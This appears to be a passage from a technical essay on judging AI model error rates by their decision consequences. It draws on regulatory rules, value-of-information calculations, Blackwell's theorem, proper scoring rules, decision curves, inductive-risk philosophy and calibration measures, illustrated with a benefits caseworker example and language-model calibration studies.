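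When a person is part of the process, the FDA wants companies to evaluate the human and the AI as a team, not only the model by itself. This is only a partial answer, because the rigour of that evaluation depends on the risk rating, which the company has already lowered by counting on the person. A company could avoid this circularity by measuring how many of the model's errors the reviewer catches, and only then rating the model's influence. Until it has that measurement, it could rate the model as if there were no reviewer.

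The AI Act contains a similar gap. A system with a listed high-risk use can avoid the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the decision, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. A company selling summaries of benefit files might argue that a summary is preparatory, since a caseworker makes the decision. But if the caseworker reads only the summary, leaving out a disability could decide the claim. A company could make much the same argument about the words "principal basis" in the American memorandum.

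### Why regulators leave the numbers out

The FDA gives two related reasons for not prescribing what every company must do. The possible uses of AI in developing and making drugs are broad and changing quickly, and the FDA says its drug centre received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. The right tests also depend on details of each development programme that a general example cannot capture. A limit of 1% wrong answers might be far too lax for Drug A and needlessly strict for a model that helps choose which of two safe factory settings to try first.

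The AI Act's reference to the state of the art suggests another reason not to write a number into the law. One set in 2024 could soon be too easy to meet, and legislators would have to keep amending it. An "appropriate" level can rise as models improve, much like the test for negligent falsehoods in *Truthful AI*.

A single figure would also need a single measure. The ICO's example of a spam filter shows that a useless model can still give a high share of correct answers, so legislators would have to choose a measure for each use before setting the figure.

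These are good reasons not to set one limit for all uses, but they are weaker reasons not to set a limit for a particular use. The manufacturer in the FDA's second example already has to meet a numerical specification for the volume in a vial of Drug B. The FDA also expects companies to set performance criteria for their models, and providers are expected to set thresholds under the AI Act, so someone writes down a number in each case. These rules lack a published figure that would show when that number is too lax. Two companies could set different limits for the same decision, and a patient or claimant could not easily find out which had accepted more errors.

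## What an answer is worth to the person deciding

A company that needs a limit on its model's errors can use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to calculate one from the harm the errors cause. In decision theory, the value of an answer is how much better someone can choose after receiving it. Two systems with the same accuracy score can therefore be worth very different amounts to the same person, and the same system can be worth a lot in one decision and nothing in another.

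### The value of information

In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard introduced a measure called the value of information, using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract. The lowest bidder wins, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The company can calculate its expected profit if it bids without the spy. It can also calculate its expected profit if it learns the rival bid before setting its own, averaging over the bids the spy might report. The difference is the value of the information, and the most the company should pay the spy.

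A caseworker can do the same sum for a claim in a summary that a language model wrote. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is false. Relying on a false claim costs *L*, while checking the claim by hand costs *c* and always reveals the truth. The caseworker expects to lose *qL* if she relies on the claim and *c* if she checks it. If she picks the cheaper option, her expected loss is

min(*qL*, *c*).

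Now suppose a separate AI system compares the summary with the file and flags claims that look wrong. A flag raises the probability that a claim is false to *q*₁, and the absence of a flag lowers it to *q*₀. If the system flags a share *f* of all claims, the caseworker's expected loss becomes

*f* × min(*q*₁*L*, *c*) + (1 − *f*) × min(*q*₀*L*, *c*).

The value of the system is the first loss minus the second. It can't be negative, because the caseworker is free to ignore the flags. It is zero whenever she would act the same with or without them, and it can't exceed the value of a system that is always right, as the lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* explain.

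The formula separates the probability of an error from how bad the error would be, but people and machines may let one affect the other. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found that small language models changed their stated probabilities when the question changed only in how bad errors would be.

### Two flags with the same accuracy

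Suppose one claim in five is false and checking a claim costs 1.5. A product that flags few claims (the "sparing flag") catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

Out of 1,000 claims, it marks 160 of the 200 false ones and 80 of the 800 true ones. It is therefore right about 160 + 720 = 880 claims, an accuracy of 88%.

If a caseworker loses 10 each time she relies on a false claim, then without the flag she loses an average of 2 per claim by relying on everything and 1.5 by checking everything, so she checks everything. With the flag, she can check only the 240 marked claims, losing 360, and rely on the other 760. Forty of those are false, so she loses another 400. Her expected loss over 1,000 claims is therefore 760, or 0.76 per claim instead of 1.5, so the flag is worth 0.74 per claim.

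If the loss from relying on a false claim, *L*, is 1, the same flag is worth nothing. Two in three marked claims are false, so relying on one causes an average loss of 0.67, which is still less than the loss from checking it. The flag is also worth nothing if *L* is 100. About 5.3% of unmarked claims are false, so relying on one would cause an average loss of 5.3, and the caseworker should check everything. The flag is 88% accurate whatever the value of *L*, but it has value only when *L* is between 2.25, where marked claims become worth checking, and 28.5, where unmarked claims do too.

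A rival product, the thorough flag, catches every false claim but wrongly marks 15% of true ones. In 1,000 claims, it classifies 200 false ones and 680 true ones correctly, so its accuracy is also 88%. The table gives the expected loss per claim for a caseworker who makes the best use of each product.

| Cost of relying on a false claim (*L*) | No flag | Sparing flag | Thorough flag |
|---|---|---|---|
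| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.48 |

The thorough flag is worse when *L* is between 2.25 and 3, because the caseworker has to check more true claims. It is better when *L* is above 3, because the losses from the sparing flag's misses outweigh the extra checks. The thorough flag is never worse by more than 0.024 per claim but can be better by as much as 1.02, so an agency with only a rough idea of *L* could safely choose it.

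Value of information differs from truth, however. A flag that was wrong about every claim would be as useful as a perfect one to a caseworker who knew this, since she could reverse it. A true statement is worth nothing to someone who already knows it. A test of truthfulness that uses this measure therefore has to assume how people read the output, and the obvious assumption is that they take it at face value. Under that assumption, the value can be negative. A caseworker who checked only the claims marked by the sparing flag when *L* was 100 would lose 4.36 per claim, nearly three times as much as if she had ignored the flag.

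### When one source is better for every decision

Sometimes we can tell which source is better without knowing the stakes. The statistician David Blackwell showed that one source is at least as good as another for every decision if, and only if, someone could produce the other by adding random noise to the first. For example, deleting a quarter of the sparing flag's marks at random would leave a flag that marks 60% of false claims and 7.5% of true ones. No caseworker could do better with that flag than with the original, whatever the stakes.

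Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved that a degraded copy is never better than the original, and proved the converse for cases with only two possibilities, such as a claim being true or false. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a general proof, building on work by Sherman and Stein. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the result for people who update their probabilities correctly and maximise their expected utility, so it does not cover a caseworker who misreads a flag.

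To be better at every value of *L*, a yes-or-no flag has to move the caseworker's probability at least as far as the other flag does in both directions. A claim marked by the sparing flag has a 66.7% chance of being false, against 62.5% for the thorough flag, so the sparing flag's marks are stronger evidence. But an unmarked claim has a 5.3% chance of being false with the sparing flag and no chance with the thorough one. Neither flag is a degraded copy of the other, so the choice depends on *L*.

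Ranking flags by accuracy can favor the worse one even when the theorem settles which is better. A flag that never marks anything is useless, like the spam filter that marks every email as spam, but it is 80% accurate in this example. It is also a degraded copy of every other flag, since anyone can produce it by throwing away the other flag's output. A flag that catches every false claim but wrongly marks 30% of true ones is only 76% accurate, yet it cuts the expected loss at *L* = 10 from 1.5 to 0.66. The flag that never marks anything is not better at any value of *L*.

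The theorem settles fewer comparisons when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a claimant has no disability, a partial one or a severe one. A test adapted from one of Blackwell's examples is never positive for people with no disability, positive half the time for those with a partial one, and always positive for those with a severe one. A second test is positive 49%, 50% and 52% of the time for the same three groups. The second test is close to a coin toss, but it is not a degraded copy of the first. If a payment depends only on whether the disability is partial, and the other two possibilities are equally likely, the first test gives no help because it is positive half the time either way, while the second helps very slightly.

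This example is extreme, and almost anyone would buy the strong test. But it suggests that one real model will rarely be better than another for every possible use, so a buyer usually needs at least a rough idea of the decision.

### The weights inside a general score

A tester might try to avoid choosing a decision by scoring a model's probabilities with a general measure such as the Brier score. This is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes.

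Some natural-looking measures are not proper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of drawing a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. A sensible forecaster gives each colour a probability of one third. If the penalty is the absolute difference between probability and outcome, her total is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone who absurdly gives every colour a probability of zero gets a total of only 1. The Brier score fixes this by squaring the differences, which lowers the sensible forecaster's total to 2/3 and leaves the other total at 1.

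Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a way of comparing forecasters that covers both proper scoring rules and choices between two options. It follows that a proper score is a weighted average of the losses people would suffer if they used the forecasts to make such choices, where the weights set how much each decision threshold counts.

The Brier score is an example of this. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability *x* of being true, and each user relies on the claim if *x* is above her own threshold *t*. For *t* to be the right threshold for her, suppose she loses *t* if she relies on a false claim and 1 − *t* if she fails to rely on a true one. Suppose also that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

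- If the claim is false, users with thresholds below *x* rely on it and lose *t* each. The average loss over all users is ∫₀ˣ *t* d*t* = *x*²/2.
- If the claim is true, users with thresholds above *x* fail to rely on it and lose 1 − *t* each. The average loss is ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *x*)²/2.

Doubling these average losses gives *x*² and (1 − *x*)², which are the Brier scores for a false claim and a true one. For instance, a false claim with a stated probability of 70% has a Brier score of 0.49 and causes these users an average loss of 0.245.

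Other scores have different weights. The log score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Levinstein gives the weights for three proper scores, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows how accuracy relates to them.

| Score | How much each threshold counts |
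|---|---|
| Accuracy | Only a threshold of 50% counts |
| Brier score | All thresholds count equally |
| Log score | A threshold of 1% or 99% counts about 25 times as much as 50% |
| Spherical score | A threshold of 50% counts nearly three times as much as one close to 0% or 100% |

The *L*/(1 + *L*) rule gives a threshold of 50% for someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, and few doctors or benefits agencies are in that position.

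The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which gives little weight to decisions where errors are serious. In the flag example, a caseworker should rely on a claim only if its probability of being true is above 1 − 1.5/*L*, where *L* is the loss from an error. This threshold is 85% when *L* is 10 and 98.5% when *L* is 100. All decisions with *L* above 100 therefore fall within the top 1.5% of thresholds and together get 1.5% of the weight. The calculation also scales every decision to the same total stakes, so a large decision counts no more than a small one with the same threshold.

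Levinstein argues that the right way to score a forecast depends on the decisions someone expects to face. When you are buying insurance, it matters a great deal whether the chance of your house burning down is 1% or 0.01%, so a score for that forecast should give a lot of weight to low thresholds. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the chance is above or below about 50%, and the difference between 1% and 0.01% wouldn't affect whether you cancel a picnic.

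Someone might have fair reasons for choosing a score without considering decisions. A testing company could choose the Brier score because it is simple and familiar. Some philosophers value accurate beliefs for their own sake, and Levinstein accepts that they may yet find a justification for proper scores that does not mention decisions. A supporter of a uniform standard can therefore object that describing a score by its weights on decision thresholds is only a way of rewriting it. But the score ranks models the same way whatever the reason for choosing it, and a hospital that buys the top-ranked model gets the one that suits those weights. If the hospital's own decisions have thresholds near 2%, that model may be the wrong one for it.

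### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers have a practical method for comparing models at the thresholds that matter to them. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 under the name decision curve analysis. It uses a measure called net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts those it selects wrongly, after converting the second group into the same units:

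net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Here *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk at which a doctor would just be willing to treat.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical test for men whose blood results suggest they may have prostate cancer. Out of 100 such men, 10 have a high-grade cancer that would benefit from early treatment. The test finds 4 of them and wrongly selects 9 of the other 90 men for a biopsy. Suppose a doctor would do up to 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. Her threshold is then 10%, which means she treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The 9 unnecessary biopsies therefore cancel out one of the cancers found, so the net benefit is 4 − 1 = 3 cancers per 100 men.

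Giving everyone a biopsy would find all 10 cancers but cause 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0. Doing no biopsies also has a net benefit of 0. The test is therefore worth using at this threshold, even though it is right about fewer men (85 in 100) than assuming that nobody has high-grade cancer (90 in 100).

A doctor who worried more about missing a cancer might set the threshold at 5%, which means treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The test's net benefit would then be about 3.5, compared with 5.3 for giving everyone a biopsy. The test has the higher net benefit only if the threshold is above about 7%.

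A decision curve plots net benefit at each threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Vickers and colleagues stop their graph at 20% because they think no patient or doctor could reasonably demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. They recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. If two curves cross within that range, as the curves for the two flags would, the choice depends on the threshold.

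The method also penalises bad calibration. Dividing all of a model's predictions by ten would leave the patients in the same order of risk, so a score based only on that order would not change. But a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

The method is attractive because researchers can apply it directly to test results, without the separate data on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis usually requires, as Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) explain in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. The costs still determine the threshold, however. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which traces the net benefit formula back to Peirce, warns that the underlying gains and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reasonably reply that a prediction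 cannot guide the decision if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high enough to justify a biopsy, and that anyone who does act on the prediction is already using a threshold.

### The dispute over averaging

Decision curves are now common in medicine. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* (2025), for example, uses them to judge a model that predicts whether liver cancer will return after a transplant. They are much less common in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no predictions reported accuracy. At the third, a health conference, the most popular metric measures only how well a model ranks patients. Fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scoring rules.

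Researchers also disagree about what should replace accuracy. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score does not measure clinical usefulness, because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. They preferred net benefit at particular thresholds. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but would address it by averaging over a narrower range of thresholds.

Their method, which they have revised since 2025, first moves any prediction outside the chosen range to the nearest end of it. If the reasonable thresholds run from 5% to 20%, a prediction of 60% becomes 20%, since a doctor using any threshold in that range would treat the patient either way. They then calculate the Brier score and subtract the part that comes from limiting the range. The result is proportional to the average loss across the range, so a hospital does not have to choose a single threshold.

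Flores and colleagues compared models for a decision about tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent breast cancer. Experts disagree on how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, with recommendations from 1.66% to 3%. Three of the models were ordinary, and the fourth was modified to use an internal threshold of 2%. The modified model's ordinary Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of the other three. But between 1.66% and 3%, the range that matters for this decision, its score was about 18% better, at 0.000545 against 0.000662 for each of the others.

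The modified model was built for a threshold of 2%, so its good performance near 2% is not surprising. The example shows that the ranking can reverse on real medical data, but not how often this happens. Even so, a hospital choosing among the four models by their ordinary Brier scores would have rejected the best one for this decision.

Net benefit and the loss used by Flores and colleagues rank models in the same way at any single threshold. They differ when averaged over patients with different preferences. Net benefit gives every correctly treated patient the same value. Flores and colleagues object that men with prostate cancer may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, so a man who minds them more also gains less from correct treatment. Their measure allows for this, but it assumes that missing a cancer is equally bad for everyone.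 That assumption may be no more realistic in some cases, since a missed cancer might be worse for a patient with young children than for one in his nineties.

### More than two options

These calculations all compare two options, but real decisions often have more. The caseworker might also phone the claimant, which is easier than a full check but less reliable. Suppose the loss is 10 for relying on a false claim, 1.5 for a full check and 0.5 for a call, and that a call catches 60% of false claims. Her expected loss is then 10*q* if she relies on the claim, 0.5 + 4*q* if she calls and 1.5 if she does a full check. She should rely on the claim if *q* is below about 8%, call if it is between 8% and 25%, and do a full check above that.

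This choice is equivalent to two smaller ones. Moving from no check to a call costs 0.5 and saves 6 if the claim is false. Moving from a call to a full check costs another 1 and saves the remaining 4. Her lowest expected loss is therefore

min(6*q*, 0.5) + min(4*q*, 1),

which gives the same answer as comparing all three options directly. Any choice from a fixed list of options splits up in this way, as long as it depends on a single yes-or-no fact. Schervish's result therefore covers more decisions than it seems to.

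The extra option lowers the flag's value from 0.74 to 0.54 because it gives the caseworker a better alternative when she has no flag. Without a flag, she would now telephone about every claim and lose 1.3 on average instead of 1.5. With the sparing flag, she would still do best to check the marked claims and rely on the rest, at a loss of 0.76.

When there are more than two possible truths, as with the three levels of disability, a single probability is not enough. The evaluator needs a table that gives the loss for every combination of the true answer and the chosen one. The principle is the same as with two answers, but someone has to fill in many more losses, because five possible answers allow 20 mistakes. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) uses such tables to test models that assign probabilities to a list of answers.

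### Many claims in one text

A caseworker does not make a separate decision about each claim in a summary. Levinstein suggests adding up the scores for individual claims, giving more weight to those people are likely to act on. Whether it will rain should count for more than whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. Lei and colleagues similarly give each question in their benchmark its own penalty for errors.

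Blackwell proved that if one source is better than another for every decision about each claim, it is also better for every decision about all the claims together, provided the errors are independent. But errors in a summary are often related, and two errors that are harmless separately can do serious damage together.

Suppose a benefit is available to anyone with at least one of two medical conditions, and a claimant has both. A summary that leaves out one condition does her no harm, but a summary that leaves out both costs her the payment, a loss of 100. Two models each omit each condition 10% of the time. One makes its omissions independently, so it leaves out both conditions in 1% of summaries, for an expected loss of 1. The other sometimes skips the page that lists both conditions, so it leaves out both in 10% of summaries, for an expected loss of 10. A test that scored each claim separately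 would give both models the same score.

The agency can avoid this problem by treating the whole summary as a single piece of information about whether the claimant qualifies. It could have one group of caseworkers decide a set of cases from the summaries and another decide the same cases from the full files, then count the wrongful refusals and awards that the summaries cause. This would also catch omissions that a ban on false statements misses, without anyone having to list in advance what a summary should contain.

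This test needs many files, however. If a model's summaries change only 1% of decisions, 1,000 files will produce about 10 changed decisions, and some of those will reflect ordinary disagreement between caseworkers. Checking individual claims gives far more data from each file and helps a developer find out what is going wrong. The results of the full test also apply only to that benefit and its rules. If the law changed so that claimants needed both conditions, omitting either one would lead to a wrongful refusal. The model that omits them together would then be the better choice, because it would cause wrongful refusals in 10% of cases, against 19% for the other model.

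## The case for calibrated probabilities that leave the decision to the user

A benefits agency can test summaries against its own rules because it knows which decision they feed, but a provider that sells one model to thousands of customers usually doesn't know which decisions its outputs will feed. The provider could instead have the model attach a calibrated probability to each claim, the same for every user, and let each user compare it with their own decision threshold. On this view, the stakes matter only when somebody acts on the report and should not affect what the AI system reports.

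Michael, Moore and colleagues argue that well-calibrated confidence is a more realistic aim than stating only truths, which no system can do because its information is incomplete and some things are uncertain for everyone.

### Toxic drugs and belt buckles

Philosophers of science argued about the same division of labour in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists cannot leave weighing the stakes to other people, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting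 a hypothesis inductive risk.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a judgement about the stakes, but concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In one of his examples, a physician wants to give children a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus, and a vet wants to give the same batch to pet monkeys. Suppose tests make it 99.5% likely that the batch is safe, and the vet needs 99% while the physician needs 99.99%. Accepting the hypothesis that the batch is safe would mislead the physician, and rejecting it would mislead the vet. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because it is wrong for everyone who needs less certainty. If the scientist reports the 99.5% probability instead, both can decide correctly.

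The one alternative Jeffrey allowed was to judge the hypothesis separately for each use. An AI system would have to do much the same to meet a decision-relative standard, but the system or its provider would then need information about each use.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.5%, and that this acceptance also depends on the stakes. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that science does not look much like his picture of it. For example, textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

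Rudner's objection seems right at least about testing, because somebody has to decide how thoroughly to check a probability before others rely on it. As with the model for Drug A, a stricter limit needs a much larger test. The vet's limit of 1% would require about 300 batches without a failure, while the physician's limit of 0.01% would require about 30,000.

### Choices made before there is a probability

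Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make choices with serious consequences long before they have a result to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists re-examined the slides from the female rats in 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree how to classify some of the growths, so they took a majority vote.

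A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer, which may lead to weak regulation and more illness. Treating them all as cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because rats on higher doses had other liver damage that pathologists could recognise. By the time a regulator sees an estimate of the cancer risk, the pathologists have already chosen how to classify borderline growths.

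The same thing can happen when a developer calibrates a language model. Suppose a benefit file says that a claimant can walk 50 metres on a good day, and the model's summary says that she "can walk short distances". Someone has to mark that claim right or wrong. Lenient marking might count 95% of such claims as right, and strict marking only 80%. A model could be perfectly calibrated to either, and a caseworker who sees "95%" can't tell which marking the developer used.

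Some of these choices can still go to the user. The pathologists could have reported clear tumours, borderline growths and clearly harmless ones separately, and a developer could publish its marking rules. But nobody could pass on every choice behind a number, and few users would want them all. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment by objecting that the argument from inductive risk relies on a poor model of scientific reasoning, in which scientists test a hypothesis and then accept or reject it. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, grant that this objection works against some versions of the argument, but reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal rule can settle. The pathologists' vote supports this reply, since the pathologists had to classify each growth somehow,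 whatever statistical method came afterwards.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These scientists must report their results in a form policymakers can use, and choosing that form involves value judgements. A chatbot that turns an internal estimate into "probably" raises a similar problem.

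### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

Some philosophers go further and argue that the stakes affect whether a person knows something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. On this view, a caseworker who has seen one bank statement might know that a claimant's savings are below the limit when she is writing an internal note, but not when the same figure will decide the claim, even though the figure is true and her evidence is the same in both cases. If this view is right, a rule that an AI system should assert only what it knows could not set the same standard for every use.

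Much of the support for the view comes from intuitions about cases like this one. *Are folks purists or pragmatic encroachers* points out that experiments have not consistently found that stakes change people's judgements about knowledge, and that where they do find an effect, pragmatic encroachment may not be the best explanation. In *The pragmatics of pragmatic encroachment*, Lutz instead explains the cases by the norms of conversation. Telling someone who is about to act that you "know" something may suggest that they needn't check. The dispute matters less for a system that reports probabilities, because an estimate of 95% is not a claim to knowledge.

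### How a low calibration error can mislead

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |average confidenceᵦ − share rightᵦ|,

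where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total.

Suppose a model gives 900 claims a 70% chance of being true, and 70% of them are. It gives another 100 claims a 99% chance, but only 90 of those are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, which looks excellent.

Suppose a caseworker loses 100 if she relies on a false claim and 1.5 if she checks a claim, so her threshold for relying on one is 98.5%. She checks the 900 claims and relies on the other 100. She expects one of those 100 to be false, for a loss of 100, but ten are false and she loses 1,000. She would have lost only 150 by checking them. The average is low because the model is well calibrated on the claims she would have checked anyway.

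Bins can also hide errors completely. Suppose a model gives half the claims in the top bin 91% and the other half 99%, but 99% of the first half are true and only 91% of the second. The average confidence is 95% and 95% of the claims are true, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. The caseworker would rely on the claims given 99%, which are true less often than the others.

Without bins, however, the ECE can jump when the probabilities barely change, as Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. If a model gives every claim 50% and half are true, its ECE is 0. If it gives the true claims 50.1% and the false ones 49.9%, its ECE rises to about 0.5, even though its forecasts are slightly better.

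A high ECE can be harmless too. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because she would make the same choice every day with corrected forecasts.

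### Calibrated and useless

If one claim in five is false, a model that gives every claim an 80% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) calls this a base-rate forecaster. Such a model does not help a caseworker choose which claims to check, so she acts as she would without it.

A forecaster can also be badly calibrated but informative. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a model gives every true claim 75% and every false one 25%. Its ECE is 0.25, but anyone who notices the pattern can tell every true claim from every false one. Supporters of honest probabilities therefore have to ask both for calibration and for probabilities that differ between likely and unlikely claims.

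### Calibration for a particular set of decisions

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a company that sells a model for diagnosing skin diseases to many hospitals. The hospitals differ in which treatments they have available and how bad they consider each mistake, and the company does not know these details.

Ordinary calibration does little to protect these hospitals, because it usually covers only the model's most likely answer. Suppose the model gives each patient in a group an 80% chance of a harmless mole, 19% of a harmless wart and 1% of melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If 80% of the group do have moles, the model counts as calibrated. But 5% of the group might have warts and 15% melanoma. A doctor who does a biopsy at a 5% risk of melanoma would rely on the model's 1% and wrongly send all of these patients home.

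Zhao and colleagues show that this kind of calibration protects only people who are choosing between giving an answer and saying "I don't know", and for whom all wrong answers are equally bad. Calibrating every combination of probabilities would protect everyone, but the amount of data needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of possible diagnoses.

They propose a compromise called decision calibration. The provider names a set of loss functions, each of which gives the loss for every combination of an action and a true outcome. A model is decision-calibrated for that set if users can correctly predict their average losses from its probabilities:

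average loss if outcomes followed the model's probabilities = average loss with the real outcomes.

This has to hold for every loss function in the set and for every decision rule that is best under one of them. A hospital whose loss function is in the set then knows that it cannot do better by treating patients as if it had another user's loss function from the set. It also knows in advance the average loss from its mistakes. However, the guarantee does not apply to individual patients.

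Zhao and colleagues found a way to achieve this for all users who choose among a limited number of actions, without needing an exponential amount of data. In tests on images of skin lesions and everyday objects, it led to better decisions than earlier recalibration methods. The provider still doesn't need to know any particular hospital's losses, but it needs some idea of how many options its users have.

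### Bounding what any user can lose

Kleinberg and colleagues try to protect users the forecaster knows nothing about. Their measure, U-calibration, is the most that any user could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of using the base rate every time, provided that users' gains and losses stay within fixed limits. They prove that training a forecaster to do well on a single score, such as the Brier score, does not guarantee that this loss will be small.

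U-calibration is lenient, though. The model that gives true claims 75% and false ones 25% gets a perfect result, because nobody does worse with it than with the base rate of 50%. But a caseworker who trusted its numbers and checked any claim rated below 85% would check every claim, even though the model separates true claims from false ones perfectly.

Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss measures this waste. It is the most that any user could gain from replacing each stated probability with the actual frequency, for example 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%. They show that if payoffs range from 0 for a user's worst outcome to 1 for her best, this loss is at most twice the expected calibration error (ECE).

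Even within this bound, a user can lose a lot if her worst outcome is terrible. With the ECE of 0.009 in the earlier example, no user can lose more than 1.8% of the difference between her best and worst outcomes. The caseworker's worst outcome is a loss of 100, so the bound allows an extra loss of 1.8 per claim. Checking every claim would have meant a loss of 1.5 per claim. Miscalibration added 0.85 to that, which raised her losses by more than half while staying well within the bound.

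Calibration decision loss is also hard to measure. If a model gives a slightly different probability to every claim, each probability appears only once in a test, attached to a claim that is either true or false. With hindsight, a user would have done better to treat each probability as 0% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model looks faulty, however large the test. Bairaktari and colleagues get around this by having users round the probabilities before acting on them, so that a test contains many claims with the same rounded value. Their measure limits the losses of any user who does this. But a caseworker with a threshold of 98.5% can't round to the nearest 5%, and finer rounding needs a larger test.

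### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

In tests by Michael, Moore and colleagues, 11 language models gave an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. One test asked them to predict the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the prediction was within a given number of years. When it had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. Across the whole test, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.037 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.150 for six ordinary chat models.

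Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models are not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent models, but its Brier score of 0.367 was by far the worst of the 15 they tested. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, so a user with a threshold of 40% and one with a threshold of 75% would nearly always have made the same decision. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, used the whole range and was somewhat underconfident. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, close to the best models, but one person is too few for a reliable comparison.

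Sharma and colleagues tested systems that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, so that software can act on them directly. They compared each system's expected calibration error with the error that a perfectly calibrated system would show by chance in a test of the same size. Almost every system had a larger error than this on almost every question. A commercial system called Jev was mostly underconfident, while another was mostly overconfident on the questions it got wrong. Whether a system was overconfident or underconfident also varied between questions, so no single correction would fix its probabilities.

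When some mistakes are worse than others, a user who correctly chose the action with the lowest expected loss according to Jev's probabilities could end up with a higher loss than one who simply took its most likely answer. This is a serious problem for leaving the decision to the user. Jev's confidence was still useful for ranking its answers, since the least confident ones were the most likely to be wrong.

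### Internal confidence and the effect of training

A model's internal activity may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern in models' internal activity that gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, and another, almost unrelated pattern that governs stated confidence. Adjusting the activity so that stated confidence matched the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error. Users of commercial models normally can't make this adjustment because they have no access to the internal activity.

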